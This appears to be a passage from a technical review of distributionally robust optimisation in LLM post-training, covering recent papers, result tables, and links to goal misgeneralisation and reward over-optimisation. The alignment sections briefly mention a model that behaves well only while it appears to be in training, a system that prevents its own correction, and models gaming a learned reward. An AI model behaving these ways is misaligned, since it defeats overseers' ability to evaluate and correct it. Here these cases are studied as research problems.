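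They group problems by the model's current ability. They track how often at least one of eight answers to each problem is correct, and sort the problems into ten groups by this rate, so problems change group as the model improves. An adversary gives group $b$ a weight of $e^{\eta S_b}$, where $S_b$ is a moving average of the group's loss and $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength, in place of a radius. They set $\eta$ to 0.65, so a difference of 1 in average loss gives a weight ratio of 1.9, and they cap each weight at 15.

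This is less of a worst case than it sounds. GRPO standardises the rewards for each problem, so they average zero whether the model solved it in one of its four attempts or three. By the paper's formula, the loss that determines the weights therefore contains little direct information about difficulty, at least until the model has changed since writing the answers. Most of the weight ended up on groups with success rates of 60% to 90%, which Panaganti and colleagues call the reasoning frontier. More weight on unsolved problems would not have helped much, because when all four answers are wrong, the standardised rewards are all zero and the model has no better answer to learn from.

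A second mechanism chooses how many answers the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues call it an adversary too, though it is meant to help the learner by reducing noise in the updates. Ideally, the number of answers for each problem is proportional to the square root of that problem's variance. If half the problems have a variance of 1 and half a variance of 9, the first half should get two answers each and the second half six. The average noise is then 1.0, compared with 1.25 when every problem gets four answers.

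They trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct, in per cent:

| Model size | GRPO | Adaptive weights | Adaptive number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 9% to 13% are relative, or 5 to 7 percentage points in absolute terms. Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint and did not test the two mechanisms together. In a smaller test of the weights alone, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate the models under distribution shift and that generalising to new distributions was not their main aim. The results are good evidence for distributing training effort unevenly, but they do not show that the models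 would do better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### Weighting parts of an answer

A long answer can contain one bad step among many good ones. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the adversary weight spans of text within each answer. They start a new span where the model chose a token (a word or part of a word) to which it gave a probability below 5%. Each span must have at least 16 tokens, and each answer can have at most eight spans. The baseline, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), gives a separate reward to each token.

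The radii are small. The KL radius is 0.01, and the chi-square radius is 0.1, or 0.05 if the divergence is defined with a factor of one half. If a given set of spans starts with 10% of the weight, the adversary can raise its share to about 14.5% with the KL ball and 19.5% with the chi-square ball.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the loss on a token the model has just generated is minus its "advantage", which estimates how much better that choice was than the model's average behaviour. The adversary therefore gives more weight to spans that turned out worse than expected, so training focuses more on avoiding bad steps than on repeating good ones.

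These are the accuracies for Llama3-8B after training on 10,000 mathematics examples:

| Test | RTO | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same, with a prompt to reason step by step | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The chi-square version gained 5.5 points on school mathematics, which Jin and colleagues consider closest to the training data, but only 0.8 points on the same problems in Spanish. If the method worked mainly by preparing the model for distribution shift, one would expect the larger gain on the Spanish problems. The competition test has 500 problems, so each score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and every result comes from a single training run.

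Dividing answers into spans seems to matter for the chi-square version. When Jin and colleagues weighted whole answers instead, its competition score fell from 22.4% to 18.6%, while the KL version's score barely changed. On code tasks with Qwen3-8B, the chi-square version beat RTO by 0.6, 8.4 and 2.1 points on three benchmarks. Imitating example solutions did about as well on two of these, so the RTO baseline was weak there. Robust training took about 16% longer than RTO.

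### Following the weakest data source

Post-training often combines several data sources, such as code, mathematics and general questions, and the source on which the model performs worst can change many times during training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, counted an average of 20 to 41 such changes per 1,000 steps, depending on the type of training. Their method draws each batch from one source and measures the loss only on that source, so its information about the others becomes outdated.

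The method draws next from the source with the highest score, which is the source's recent average loss plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recent observations. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a source with a loss of 0.8 and 40 recent observations scores 0.96, and one with a loss of 0.7 and four observations scores 1.20, so the method draws from the second. Old observations gradually lose weight, so a neglected source's bonus grows until the method draws from it again.

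Zang and colleagues measure success by dynamic minimax regret. With $R_k(\theta_t)$ for the expected loss on source $k$ at step $t$, and $\theta^*$ for the model with the lowest worst-source loss, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \max_k R_k(\theta_t) - T\max_k R_k(\theta^*).$$

This regret subtracts the same amount for every source, whereas the minimax regret of Agarwal and Zhang subtracts the lowest achievable loss on each distribution separately. The aim is therefore still ordinary group DRO, with no radius and no allowance for unavoidable errors. For $K$ sources and convex losses, the average regret per step after $T$ steps shrinks like $(K/T)^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. No method with the same limited information can improve on this rate in the worst case.

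The table compares the method with uniform sampling when models are trained by imitating example answers, by DPO and by GRPO. "Weakest" means the lowest accuracy across sources or, for imitation, the lower of two test accuracies.

| Training | Model | Weakest, uniform | Weakest, adaptive | Average, uniform | Average, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
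| Imitation | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| DPO | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| GRPO, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| GRPO, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The weakest result improved in all six cases, and the average fell slightly in three. The extra computing time was too small to measure reliably. The competing method AutoMixAlign subtracts the loss of a specialist model trained on each source, to allow for unavoidable errors. It did slightly better on Qwen2.5-3B (80.3%) and equally well on Llama3.2-3B, but it has to train all the specialists first. Except in the imitation runs, the test questions come from the same sources as the training data, so the experiments cover changes in the mix of sources but not new sources.

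### Goals that the training data do not separate

Alignment research studies whether AI systems pursue what people intend. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) list DRO among the training algorithms that might preserve aligned behaviour under distribution shift. They distinguish this from preserving capability. In a new setting, a system may become confused, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

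Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training.

DRO can help if the two goals require different behaviour in some training levels. Suppose the coin is not at the right end in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes right fails on those levels, so its average error is 1%. An agent that looks for the coin has a harder skill to learn and fails on 2% of levels of each kind. Ordinary training selects the first agent because its average error is lower. If the levels are labelled by coin position, group DRO selects the second, because its worst-group error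 is 2% and the first agent's is 100%. Group DRO still selects the second agent if each group's weight is capped at five times its share of the training levels, because the worst-case errors are then 5% for the first agent and 2% for the second.

Without the group labels, capping the weight on each level at 5 gives worst-case errors of 5% for the agent that goes right and 10% for the one that seeks the coin. The wrong agent still scores better, because reweighting individual examples does not change how models rank on yes-or-no errors like these. Even group DRO can fail, as it did on the bird photographs, if the agent memorises the few exceptions.

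If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching that end have the same loss $\ell_i$ on every training example. The weighted average $\frac1n\sum_i L_i\ell_i$ is then the same for both goals under any weights, so their worst-case losses are equal at every radius. Which goal the agent learns depends on the network's structure, its initial parameters and the optimiser. The same problem can occur with preference data. If the longer answer was also the more helpful one in every comparison, a reward model can learn to score length, and no reweighting of those comparisons will distinguish length from helpfulness.

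A Wasserstein adversary can create a level with the coin in a new place, but it doesn't supply the correct action for that level. If the training data are recorded moves and the adversary keeps the label "go right" after moving the coin to the left, training reinforces the shortcut of always going right. The problem is hardest when a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training, because its training examples then contain no failures to reweight.

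### Adding the missing cases

Ji and colleagues classify adversarial training separately, as a way of changing the data. For language models, this usually means that people or programs search for prompts that produce bad behaviour, someone decides what the model should have done, and the model is trained on the new examples. Collecting broader data works similarly but without a targeted search. In the video game, it would mean putting the coin in many different places.

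Both approaches add new situations with correct judgements about them, which reweighting does not. They fail when the search misses a situation or when the judges cannot recognise bad behaviour, for instance in a long piece of code that none of them fully understands. DRO can make better use of the examples the search finds. A hundred new examples in a dataset of 100,000 carry only 0.1% of the weight in the average loss, but DRO can give them much more if they are labelled as a group.

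### Correcting mistakes after deployment

Some settings may not require a model to be robust to distribution shift before deployment. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano considers situations where no small number of decisions matters very much. In these situations, developers can keep training the system on the inputs it receives in deployment. When those inputs change, performance drops temporarily while people judge the new behaviour and the new cases are added to the training data.

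The harm from a shift is roughly the number of extra mistakes before the update times the harm from each. If an assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, and a change in its users makes it get an extra 10% wrong until it receives an update five days later, it makes 500 extra mistakes. That may be acceptable if each one wastes a minute of somebody's time. Robust training could reduce the mistakes during those five days, but in the long run most of the improvement comes from the new data. The approach still depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, which is the part of alignment Christiano wanted to isolate.

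Correcting failures after deployment does not work when a single decision can do irreversible harm, or when a system can prevent its own correction. In these cases, the system has to be robust before it is deployed. DRO gives a guarantee in advance, but only on the expected loss over a distribution. This loss can be low even when a rare disaster is possible, unless the loss function penalises that disaster heavily enough.

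### When a model changes its own inputs

Xu and colleagues call the shifts discussed so far, which come from new users or new tasks, exogenous. They contrast these with endogenous shift, which arises because the trained model behaves differently from the one that produced the data. For example, a coding agent that edits a file will later read its own edit. Ji and colleagues discuss systems that change their own inputs as a further source of alignment problems.

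The case for a bounded shift is that developers can limit how much a model changes at once. Suppose that, in every situation, the new model's choice of action differs from the old model's by at most 0.001 in total variation, and that the environment responds to actions as before. One can then pair the two models' choices so that they disagree with probability at most 0.001 at each step. Over $H$ steps, the distributions of everything that happens differ by at most $1 - 0.999^H$:

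| Steps | Largest possible total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 |

For short tasks, this sets the radius from a known limit on the model, without a guess about the world. Developers can also restrict the available actions, or collect new data after each small update so that the next radius is measured from the current behaviour. Reinforcement learning already does part of this by training on answers the current model has just written.

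But the table also shows that the bound allows almost any change after 10,000 steps, which weakens the argument because agents are most useful on long tasks. The assumption about the environment may fail too, because people adapt to a model by asking it different questions or trying to exploit it. And even a shift with a small total variation distance can include situations absent from the training data, which a reweighting adversary cannot simulate.

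Optimisation can also push a model towards the inputs where its training signal is wrong. Mandal and colleagues mention earlier findings that training a language model against a learned reward can raise the score while the true quality of the answers falls. As the score rises, the model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and they include some that the reward model overrates. Sampling fresh answers from the current model does not solve this if the same reward model scores them. A robust reward model may delay the problem, but its radius is defined around the old preference data, while how far the language model moves from that data depends on how long and how hard it is optimised.
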